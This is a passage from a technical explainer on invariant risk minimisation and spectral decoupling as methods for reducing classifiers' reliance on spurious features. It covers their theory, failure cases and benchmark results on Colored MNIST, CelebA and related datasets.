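Researchers usually deal with this by training with ERM before turning on the large penalty. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) follows the original schedule, with the switch at step 190 and values of λ from 10,000 to 100,000. Other papers used smaller weights. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* tried values from 50 to 5,000, and *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) searched up to 100 and selected 20. That search used three training environments and a single pass through the data, so the closeness of 20 to the hand-calculated threshold may be a coincidence.

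IRMv1's performance also depends on how long the network is trained with ERM before the penalty is applied. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), two of whom also worked on the original IRM paper, tested IRMv1 and eight other methods on Colored MNIST. Starting from random weights, all nine methods failed at each of the five penalty weights tried. IRMv1 reached 54.0% test accuracy this way, compared with 68.9% after initial ERM training. Too much initial training was also harmful, and lowered accuracy by more than 20 points for some methods. Zhang et al. chose the penalty weight and stopping point using test performance, so the reported accuracies are, if anything, too high.

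In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a network that had learned only shape and trained it with the largest penalty weight in their search. Its test accuracy fell as it began to use colour again. They suggest that the penalty may be too weak to keep the network relying only on shape, or that predictors which use colour may also satisfy it. The first explanation fits the calculation above, in which some use of colour always lowers the training objective.

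Estimating the penalty from small batches of images biases it upwards, because the square of a noisy gradient is positive on average even when the true gradient is zero. For the shape-only predictor and batches of 512 images, the bias is about 0.0004 per environment, which becomes about 40 when multiplied by a λ of 91,257. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying the gradients from two separate batches drawn from the same environment. The errors in the two gradients are independent, so their product averages to zero.

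### What IRM needs from the data

IRM requires each training example to be labelled with the environment it came from. Splitting one dataset at random does not help, because both halves have the same correlations. Splitting by an arbitrary variable may produce environments that differ, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that IRM is meant to find.

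Some later methods are designed to work without these labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one called ZIN, which learns how to divide the data while it learns the features. ZIN still needs extra information about each example to guide the division.

The spurious correlation must also differ between environments. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments of Colored MNIST, a colour-only predictor with 85% confidence would have a gradient of zero in each. Its loss would be lower than a shape-only predictor's, so IRMv1 would favour colour at every λ.

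The relation between the reliable features and the label, however, must stay the same across environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, describes this combination of varying spurious correlations and a fixed task relation as crucial to IRM's success. Suppose careless labelling in one environment made digit shape agree with the label 70% of the time there, compared with 80% in the other. Shape would then incur a penalty too. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, the IRMv1 objective would favour keeping colour and discarding shape.

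How many environments are enough? For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. If the input has d dimensions and the representation keeps r of them (its rank), there must be more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and they must differ in sufficiently varied ways. An invariant predictor found in these environments is then invariant in all the others that the theorem covers. With 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, the condition requires more than 12 environments. With a representation of rank 1, it requires more than 39. Representations that keep more information need fewer environments.

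In practice, fewer environments may be enough. The regression example has d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments, but two were enough. The larger experiment had 20 inputs and only three environments. Kamath and colleagues prove that in the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, any two different environments identify the same invariant predictors as the whole family of environments.

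Neural networks are not linear, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar theorem for them. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, provide a guarantee without assuming linearity. They show that a solution to the two-level problem has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments in which the stable features have the same relation to the label. Among their conditions are:

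- Every representation that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in all the others.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of the stable features.
- The representation has more dimensions than the stable features.
- In classification, the stable features never determine the label with certainty.

The result depends mainly on the first condition, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave open when that condition holds in their general setting. In the cow example, the second condition would require the training photos to include every kind of cow that the classifier might be shown, but not every background.

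Their guarantee also assumes an exact solution to the two-level problem. IRMv1 uses a weaker test, checking only whether rescaling the logits would lower the loss. Kamath and colleagues and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) both construct cases where a predictor passes or nearly passes this test while relying on spurious features.

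## When does invariant risk minimisation leave the spurious feature in place?

Some predictors that use the spurious feature have an IRMv1 penalty of zero. IRM's original two-level problem is stricter, but it also allows such predictors when the environments are too few or too easy to tell apart.

### A bad predictor with zero penalty

Kamath and colleagues found an example in their two-feature version of Colored MNIST. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere. Colour agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The label and both features take the values +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. For a predictor u·shape + v·colour, IRMv1's gradient is zero when

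u² + v² + 1.6·u·v·c = 0.8·u + v·c

Here c is the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. One solution is u = 0.8 and v = 0, the predictor that IRM is meant to find. But if u = 0.625, the two terms containing c cancel, and v = 0.331 solves the equation for every value of c. The second predictor has the lower training loss, so minimising the IRMv1 objective selects it when λ is very large.

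| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, colour 80% right | Loss, colour 75% right | Loss, colour 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 gives colour more weight than ERM does and has a higher loss when the correlation reverses. Its predictor violates the original IRM constraint because, when shape is +1 and colour is −1, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, so no single output is best in both.

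Adding more environments of the same kind would not help, because IRMv1 produces the same predictor as long as colour agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time in all of them. The problem could not have occurred in the original Colored MNIST, where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, because the extra solution exists only if that agreement is above 85%.

In this example, using the spurious feature harms a predictor's confidence but not its accuracy. All three predictors follow shape when the two features disagree, so each is right 90% of the time even after the reversal. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

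They also show that IRM itself can choose badly between two features that both have a stable relation to the label. In their example, one feature is blank more often in some environments than in others. If it is rarely blank in training, IRM relies on it, and in the worst new environments the predictor is no better than one that always outputs zero.

### More spurious features than environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski study IRM with unlimited data. In their model, the reliable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the average values of the spurious features for each class vary between environments. If everything is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than spurious features. With the same number or fewer, there is generally a predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint,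 uses spurious features and has a lower training loss than the right one.

Suppose cow photos average +2 for greenness and +1 for brightness in one country, and +1 and +2 in another. Camel photos have the same averages with the signs reversed, and the spread around each average is the same. Neither feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both countries, so IRM can't distinguish it from a reliable feature. Data from a third country where the sum had a different average for cows would show that it is unreliable.

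Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, ran a similar test with neural networks. They added a small patch to a corner of each Colored MNIST image as a second spurious feature. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the patch agreed 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. IRMv1 scored 93.5% on test images where each feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 13.4% where each agreed 10% of the time.

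A predictor that follows colour and patch when they agree, and shape when they don't, would score 94.5% and 14.5%. It would also satisfy IRM's original constraint, because colour and patch together are equally informative in both environments. The network had probably learned something close to this rule.

Invariant risk minimisation can also leave the spurious feature in place when the training environments differ only slightly. In the colour-only example from the previous section, the squared gradients of ERM's predictor added up to 0.0150. If colour agreed with the label 84% and 86% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the sum would be only 0.0006. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) generalises this result: if the training environments are very similar and spurious features allow a low loss, the penalty can stay small in training and become large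 in a new environment.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that diversity matters more than the number of environments. In one version of their linear model, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

1 / (E·γ²)

where E is the number of environments and γ measures how far the spurious features shift between them. Doubling E halves the data needed from each environment, whereas doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. But the shifts must also cover every direction in which the spurious features can vary. The differences between E averages cover at most E − 1 directions, so this model also needs more environments than spurious features.

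Zhou and colleagues construct problems where an exhaustive search could find the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm could. The result depends on the unproven assumption that a related search problem is hard, and it covers only these constructed problems.

Even with ideal environments, more than one set of variables may be invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that if the direct causes of a label are invariant, they remain so when other variables are added to the set, as long as none of those variables is an effect of the label. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set only if the environments meet two further conditions.

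### A different rule outside the training data

With non-linear networks, having enough training environments no longer guarantees that invariant risk minimisation removes the spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the reliable features on inputs close to the training data and behaves like ERM on all other inputs. In the cow example, it would ignore the background in scenes that resemble the training photos but rely on it in unfamiliar ones.

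The construction starts with a ball around each environment's average spurious features, large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples. Inside the balls, the predictor is the correct one, so its gradient is zero. Only examples outside the balls contribute to the penalty, and they become extremely rare when there are many spurious features. With 100 spurious features and balls of radius √200 (in standard deviations), their share is at most e^(−12.5), or about four in a million. The penalty shrinks roughly with the square of that share.

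A new environment may lie almost entirely outside the balls. The predictor then matches ERM on nearly every example, and if the correlation has reversed strongly enough, it gets more than 97% of them wrong. The result shows that IRMv1's objective allows such a predictor, but it does not show that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply, in effect, that if the training environments did cover all the possibilities, ERM could be expected to perform just as well.

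### Recognising the environment

IRM's constraint compares the average label, across environments, for inputs that have the same representation. If no representation occurs in more than one environment, there is nothing to compare. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how a network can satisfy the constraint in this way.

In one version of Colored MNIST, 90% of the images in the first environment have label 1, and only 10% in the second do. A network that recognised the environment could answer 1 in the first and 0 in the second and be right 90% of the time, while one that relied on shape would be right only 75% of the time. If the network that recognised the environment gave each answer with 90% confidence, its IRMv1 penalty would be exactly zero.

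The network has to infer the environment from the image, which it can do from colour. Images with label 1 are mostly green in the first environment and mostly blue in the second, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both. In the strongest version, about 94% of green digits come from the first environment and 86% of red digits come from the second. In the test environment, most images with label 1 are red.

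Guo and colleagues' repair adds a second penalty that pushes the representations of each class to have the same distribution in every environment. In one version, a second network tries to guess the environment from the representation and the label, and the main network learns to prevent it. They chose models by validation loss on the training environments and averaged test accuracy over ten runs:

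| Method | Colour strength 0.80 (%) | 0.85 (%) | 0.90 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| Matching alone | 30.4 | 29.5 | 25.5 |
| IRM with matching | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The combination recovered most of the lost accuracy at the lowest strength and none at the highest. Balancing the classes within each environment is a simpler fix, but it did not improve IRM's performance.

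Using CelebA's four groups as environments is an extreme case of this problem. Recognising the group is enough to get the label right, so a network can satisfy the constraint while relying on gender.

### Too few examples

In a finite sample, even a reliable feature has a slightly different correlation with the label in each environment. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the strength of shape and colour by up to half a percentage point in three environments. For shape, that is about the standard error with 7,500 images per environment. After this change, only the predictor that always outputs zero met the requirement that the gradient be exactly zero. IRMv1 was hardly affected at small λ, but as λ increased it abruptly switched to the same predictor. A large λ may be needed to remove colour, but it is safe only with enough data.

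*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* estimates how much data is enough for linear models with squared error. With probability at least 1 − δ, IRM comes within a distance √ε of the right predictor if the number of examples exceeds

(16·L⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ)

where L is an upper limit on the size of the gradient and H is the number of candidate predictors. Halving the distance means dividing ε by four, which takes sixteen times as many examples. The proof also assumes that the environments are sufficiently varied.

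When Bae and colleagues halved the training data from 25,000 to 12,500 images per environment, IRMv1's accuracy on recoloured digits fell from 66.9% to 58.5%. The penalty on the training data was still close to zero, so it did not indicate the drop in accuracy.

### Shifts where ERM does as well

Whether IRM can beat ERM depends on how the spurious correlation arises. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between the full input and the label does not. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* shows that ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data.

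IRM has an advantage over ERM when the label causes the spurious feature, or when a hidden factor influences both. In these cases ERM relies on the spurious feature even with unlimited data, while IRM approaches the right predictor. The proofs cover linear and polynomial relations. For polynomials of degree p in n inputs, the number of environments must grow in proportion to nᵖ, which is 10,000 for a quadratic relation with 100 inputs.

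Experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST followed this pattern. IRM did much better than ERM in the original, where the colour depends on the noisy label. In a version where the colour depends on the label noise itself, IRM's test error was 45%, compared with about 70% for ERM, but random guessing would give 50%. Neither method had a clear advantage in the covariate-shift version, where the labels have no noise and the correlation comes from selecting mostly images whose colour matches the label.

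That last version may be the closest to ordinary photo collections, because people normally label a cow by looking at the cow. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why IRM struggles when the reliable features determine the label completely. A classifier that follows the sign of u·shape + v·colour, where both features are +1 or −1, makes no errors in any training environment if u is larger than the absolute value of v, so it is optimal in all of them. If success means the fewest errors, IRM doesn't favour v = 0, however many environments are added. When v isn't 0 and the features vary continuously, a strong background could outweigh a barely visible animal.

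Ahuja and colleagues' repair is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that carry less information. Shape alone carries one bit. If colour matches shape 90% of the time, a representation that distinguishes all four combinations of shape and colour carries 1.47 bits, so the bottleneck favours shape alone. The guarantee for this case requires the reliable features to stay within their training range, but lets the spurious features go beyond theirs. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success if the reliable features can leave their range. They report that the repair was effective on a set of small linear problems and on several real datasets.

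### Other repairs

V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces IRMv1's gradient penalty with the variance of the losses across environments. This avoids the failure in the example from Kamath and colleagues, because IRMv1's bad predictor has losses of 0.15 and 0.17, whereas the right one has a loss of 0.18 in both environments.

But a reliable predictor may have different losses because one environment is noisier. In the regression from the previous section, predicting room temperature from the heater setting gives errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments. Using the thermometer reading as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both, so V-REx would keep the thermometer. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their negative results to V-REx.

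Meta-IRM, the method of Bae and colleagues, tries to stay closer to the two-level problem. It first takes a training step on one environment, then measures the loss of the updated network on another. It changes the original weights so that this second loss would have been lower, and also penalises differences between the second losses. The aim is to cope with small samples and with more spurious features than IRMv1 can handle. Bae and colleagues compared the three methods on test images with reversed correlations, over ten runs:

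| Method | Original Colored MNIST (%) | Half the training data (%) | Colour and patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 13.4 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 61.3 | 13.5 |
| Meta-IRM | 70.4 | 68.3 | 54.5 |

Meta-IRM succeeds most clearly when there is less data. With two spurious features, it is only slightly better than guessing, and it scores 58.1% when the cues are as reliable as in training. The predictor that relies on colour and patch satisfies the ideal constraint and has a lower loss, so meta-IRM's advantage with two spurious features probably comes from how it trains or when it stops. Meta-IRM needs different environments for its two steps. When Bae and colleagues used the same one for both, accuracy on the original task fell to 13.6%.

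Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. Once every training example has a large logit on the correct side, all the gradients are close to zero, whichever features produced the logits. Bayesian IRM and sparse IRM, both from 2022, address this problem. Bayesian IRM applies the penalty to a distribution of classifiers instead of a single one, while sparse IRM limits the network to a small part of its features. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* cites both as evidence that the penalty can be zero while a network still relies on spurious features.

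### What to check before training

A practitioner can start by listing the suspected spurious features. In the linear theory, two environments can rule out at most one spurious feature, and a photo collection may contain many that nobody has listed.

To measure diversity, Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, finding the gap between its highest and lowest values, and taking the median gap across features. This is quick but can mislead. When the features are shape, colour and patch, the median is 0.2 in the experiment with two spurious features, where IRMv1 fails, and only 0.1 in the original Colored MNIST, where it works.

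*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test for environments that an algorithm has inferred from the data. The test requires that no combination of spurious features predict the label in the same way in every environment. To look for a violation, one can train a small classifier on the suspected features alone and compare its accuracy and confidence across environments. If it predicts well and equally reliably in all of them, IRM does not penalise a model for using those features.

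Chen and colleagues also require the same label proportions in each environment. When they applied a common splitting method to MultiNLI, the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one inferred environment and 0.17 in the other. Reweighting can correct this, but experiments by Guo and colleagues show that balanced labels alone are not enough. To check for overlap, one can train a separate classifier for each label to predict the environment from the features. If a classifier is nearly always right, IRM has few comparable examples for that label.

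The sample must also be large enough to measure the differences between environments. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, the standard error of the measured difference is 5 percentage points with 100 images from each, and 1 point with 2,500. With at least three environments, this can be checked by holding one out, training on all the remaining data and then on half of it, and comparing performance on the held-out environment. Much worse performance with half the data suggests that IRM is short of data, even if its training penalty is close to zero.

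## How does spectral decoupling try to make a network use more than one feature?

Spectral decoupling (SD) does not need data divided into environments. It trains on the pooled data, as ERM does, and adds a penalty on the square of each logit to the loss. The argument for this penalty is based on how cross-entropy behaves once a network classifies most examples confidently.

### Gradient starvation

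In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features keep a network from learning rarer ones that are just as informative. They also calculated how long a small network takes to learn each class. In their simplest case, where all examples of a class are identical, the time to reach a given confidence is inversely proportional to the class's share of the data. At CelebA's ratio of 5.7 to 1, the rarer class would take 5.7 times as long, other things being equal.

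*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the problem with points that form two crescents, one for each class. When no straight line can separate the crescents, a network uses both coordinates and draws a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents. The same network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. SD restored the curved boundary, but longer training and several standard remedies did not. One of those remedies was weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the network's parameters.

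### Features as directions

A network has no list of features such as "colour" and "shape", so the theory needs a more abstract definition. In an extremely wide network, the parameters hardly move during training, and the logits are almost a linear function of them. A matrix Φ can then record how strongly each example's logit depends on each parameter, with one row per example. *Gradient Starvation* multiplies each row by the example's label (+1 or −1) and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions:

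YΦ = U·S·Vᵀ

Each direction in V counts as a feature. The corresponding value s in S is the feature's strength, and U gives the feature's weight in each example, which is positive where the feature supports the correct label and negative where it opposes it. The colour of a digit might correspond to one direction or be spread over several.

The network's response r to a feature measures how much the network has learned to use that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens when the network is trained with cross-entropy and a little weight decay, the two features overlap slightly in the examples, and feature 1 is stronger.

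A problem with two examples and two features, which the paper also uses, shows the effect in numbers. Feature 1 supports the correct label in both examples, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Feature 2 opposes it in the first (−0.6) and supports it in the second (0.8). Feature 2 has a strength of 2 throughout. With λ = 0.1 as the weight of either penalty, the responses at the end of training are:

| Strength of feature 1 | Weight decay: r₁ | Weight decay: r₂ | SD: r₁ | SD: r₂ |
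|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 0.53 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0.46 | 2.29 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 6.23 | 0.36 | 2.29 | 0.33 |

With weight decay, the response to feature 2 falls from 14% to 6% of the response to feature 1 as feature 1 gets stronger. Spectral decoupling keeps it at 14% however strong feature 1 becomes, though it does not make the response to feature 2 larger in absolute terms here.

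### What the penalty cancels

SD replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits:

Σᵢ [ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)·zᵢ² ]

Here zᵢ is the logit of example i, and mᵢ = yᵢ·zᵢ is its margin, which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. (This λ is unrelated to the one in IRMv1.)

To see what changes, let gᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)). This is the size of the cross-entropy gradient for example i. *Gradient Starvation* rewrites training as an equivalent problem in which these quantities change over time. With weight decay, they follow

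dg/dt = η·[ log((1 − g)/g) − (1/λ)·U·S²·Uᵀ·g ]

where η is the learning rate. The matrix U·S²·Uᵀ links the examples to one another. If two examples share a strong feature, learning it from one of them also reduces the gradient of the other.

With the penalty on the logits, an extra factor S⁻² appears in the middle:

dg/dt = η·[ log((1 − g)/g) − (1/λ)·U·S²·S⁻²·Uᵀ·g ] = η·[ log((1 − g)/g) − g/λ ]

The strengths cancel, and U·Uᵀ is the identity matrix if the network has at least as many independent directions as there are examples. Each gᵢ then changes independently of the others. The equations reach the same solution as ordinary gradient descent, but by a different path.

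The argument rests on several simplifications:

- The network is so wide that its features stay fixed during training.
- There are only two classes. (An appendix extends the derivation to more.)
- The starvation theorem considers two features at a time and assumes that they overlap only slightly. The cancellation does not need this assumption.

Real networks, including those in all the paper's image experiments, change their features as they learn, so the theory gives some reason to expect SD to help but can't guarantee it.

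### What happens to an example that colour already classifies

For a single example, the SD loss is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²/2

Its minimum is where λm = 1/(1 + e^m), which gives a margin of 1.63 for λ = 0.1 and 3.36 for λ = 0.01. This is also the point at which the last equation above comes to rest. Without the penalty there is no minimum. In the table, positive numbers push the margin up and negative ones push it down:

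| Margin | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.63 | 0.164 | 0.148 | 0.00 |
| 3.36 | 0.034 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.043 | −0.49 |

Suppose colour alone has brought a digit's margin to 5. Under ERM, relying more on colour still slightly reduces the loss on that digit. Under SD, it raises the loss both on that digit and on the exceptions, whose colour suggests the wrong label. The remaining way to reduce the loss is to find a feature that helps with the exceptions.

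A small calculation shows how this can reverse the ranking of two predictors. Assume that shape always gives the correct label and that colour agrees with it in 90% of images. One predictor uses shape alone, with a logit of 3.36. The other adds a contribution of 2 from colour. With λ = 0.01, the average losses are:

| Predictor | Margin when colour agrees | Margin when it disagrees | Cross-entropy | SD loss |
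|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 3.36 | 3.36 | 0.034 | 0.091 |
| Shape and colour | 5.36 | 1.36 | 0.027 | 0.157 |

Adding colour to shape lowers the cross-entropy loss because it helps on the many typical images more than it hurts on the few exceptions. With SD, the loss is lower when the network uses shape alone, because only a feature that is right on every image can give them all the same, optimal margin. This argument no longer holds exactly if shape is sometimes wrong.

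### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, shape is wrong for a quarter of the images because of the label noise, and colour reverses its link with the label in the test. *Gradient Starvation* pooled the two training environments for SD, so the network never learned which image came from which. Over ten runs, the accuracies were:

| Method | Training (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1 | 23.7 |
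| IRM | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| SD | 70.0 | 68.4 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The 1.3-point difference between SD and IRM is about one standard deviation across runs, so the two performed about equally well, although SD used no environment labels. But the researchers tuned every method on the test environment, and they caution that the results only show how far SD can control what a network uses. Based on this tuning, they turned the penalty on at step 450 of 2,000, about when the network began to overfit in the ordinary sense. They therefore suggest that one might find this step without the test set.

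They then tested the trained networks on altered images to see how SD worked. When they removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, ERM and SD were both right 9.4% of the time, while IRM was right 49.6% of the time. The SD network had therefore learned colour just as the ERM network had, whereas IRM had discarded it. But SD was less confident than ERM on these images, with an average prediction entropy of 0.41 compared with 0.00 (complete certainty). When the digits were present as well, shape could outweigh colour in the SD network but not in the ERM network. Their accuracies on coloured digits in this test were 67.2% for SD and 23.9% for ERM.

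This result matches SD's aim, but the penalty's optimum can't fully explain it. In the training data, when shape and colour disagree, colour is right 65% of the time. For such an image, the average SD loss is lowest at a logit that favours colour, for any λ. The penalty only brings that logit closer to zero. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would therefore still follow colour and do as badly as ERM on the test. The 68.4% must be partly due to the limited data or to the course of training, such as the late start of the penalty.

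### CelebA with four extra settings

For hair colour in CelebA, *Gradient Starvation* reports these results, with ERM and SD averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.61 | 40.35 |
| SD | 91.64 | 83.24 |
| Learning from Failure | not given | 81.24 |
| Group DRO | 91.76 | 87.78 |

SD more than doubled worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by three points. It came close to Group DRO, which needs gender labels in training, and did slightly better than Learning from Failure, which trains two networks at once.

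The penalty in this experiment was not the one above. It was (λ/2)·(z − γ)², which pulls the logit towards a target γ instead of zero, and both λ and γ had separate values for each class. The researchers chose these four numbers for the best worst-group performance:

| Class | λ | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 0.088 | 0.44 |
| Blond | 0.012 | 2.5 |

They explain that they used separate values because the classes are imbalanced. A penalty that limits all margins equally can lead a network to fit the frequent class first and merely memorise the rest.

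But the separate values also favour the answer "blond". If positive logits mean blond, the loss for a single photo is lowest at a logit of 4.0 when the person is blond and at −1.55 when they aren't. Their midpoint is 1.2, on the blond side of the usual threshold. The variant therefore works partly like moving the threshold, which alone raised plain ERM to 82.8% in Seo and Han's test. The SD experiment did not include an ERM network with a corrected threshold, so it can't separate the two effects. Choosing the settings for worst-group accuracy also requires some photos with gender labels, even though the training loss does not use them.

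### Small perturbations

The paper's remaining experiments test a different kind of robustness. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photos in 10 and 100 classes. They then made small changes to the test images, designed to cause errors.

| Dataset | Images | ERM (%) | SD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | altered | 30.1 | 67.7 |
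| CIFAR-100 | clean | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | altered | 14.3 | 24.9 |

SD roughly doubled accuracy on the altered images without reducing accuracy on the clean ones. The researchers chose λ by the average of clean and altered accuracy, so it was tuned partly for this test. The classes in these collections are equally common and the test has no known spurious feature, so the gain is not evidence about rare groups or infrequent classes.

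### Equal margins as a rival explanation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, offer another reason why SD works. In their view, ERM goes wrong because it maximises only the smallest margin, relative to the size of the weights. The other margins may be much larger, which allows the network to rely on a spurious feature.

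They demonstrate this with a linear classifier that has 300 inputs. One input is the true label (+1 or −1), so a perfect rule is available. Another is the spurious feature, which has the value +10 or −10 and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The rest are noise. A classifier trained with ERM on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly but got fewer than 40% of the test examples right, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Because the spurious input is ten times as large as the true label, a small weight on it is enough to classify the examples where it agrees with the label. The classifier then uses the noise inputs to fit the exceptions.

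In a version with 800 inputs, weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50% at best. Stronger weight decay did worse because it favours the feature that needs the smallest weight. Spectral decoupling reached 100% within 5,000 passes. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are more examples than inputs, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same positive margin must use only the true label.

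They also argue that gradient starvation cannot explain this success. The starvation theorem assumes that different examples are almost at right angles, with inner products close to zero, but in this problem two examples with the same label and the same spurious value have an inner product of 101 plus noise. The full cancellation does not apply either, because the classifier has 300 directions for 1,000 examples. Gradient starvation may still occur in wide networks, but SD evidently does not depend on it.

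In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) reach a compatible result for linear classifiers and a family of logit penalties. A penalty gives each example a finite best logit, so training gathers the logits around a target instead of increasing them indefinitely. If the data follow a normal distribution, the weights align with Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that separates the class averages as far as possible relative to the spread around them. The strength of the penalty affects the size of the weights but not their direction, so it should matter less for accuracy than whether there is a penalty at all.

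Puli and colleagues treat SD as one of four "margin control" losses, all of which lower the loss up to some margin and raise it beyond. One replaces the square with a slower-growing logarithm. The other two, σ-damp and σ-stitch, change the cross-entropy itself so that it turns upwards at large margins. They compared these with ERM, with JTT, and with Correct-n-Contrast (CNC), which trains a second network to give similar features to examples that share a label but seem to belong to different groups. Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, they used CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the spurious features are mentions of demographic groups. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over two seeds, were as follows when group labels guided the choice of settings:

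| Method | CelebA (%) | Waterbirds (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| JTT | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| CNC | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 |
| SD | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8 | 78.2 | 68.4 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 | 78.6 | 69.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 |

SD's score on CelebA is close to the original 83.24%, but ERM's is 32 points higher than before, so SD's lead shrinks from 43 points to about 9. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method, and on CelebA these two settings alone changed ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values keep the margins from growing and so have a similar effect to SD. ERM's result is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points across the two seeds.

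SD was much less sensitive to those settings. ERM exceeded 60% on CelebA with only two of the eight combinations, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight, once its own settings were tuned for each combination.

Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison without group labels, choosing settings by accuracy averaged over the classes:

| Method | CelebA (%) | Waterbirds (%) | CivilComments (%) |
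|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| SD | 70.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 74.2 | 77.9 | 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 70.8 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 76.7 | 74.5 | 66.0 |

SD lost 11 points on CelebA but about 2 on the other two datasets, and it stayed ahead of ERM on all three. None of the four losses was best on every dataset. With only two seeds, the small differences between the losses mean little. Their similar gains suggest that limiting the margins matters more than the exact form of the penalty.

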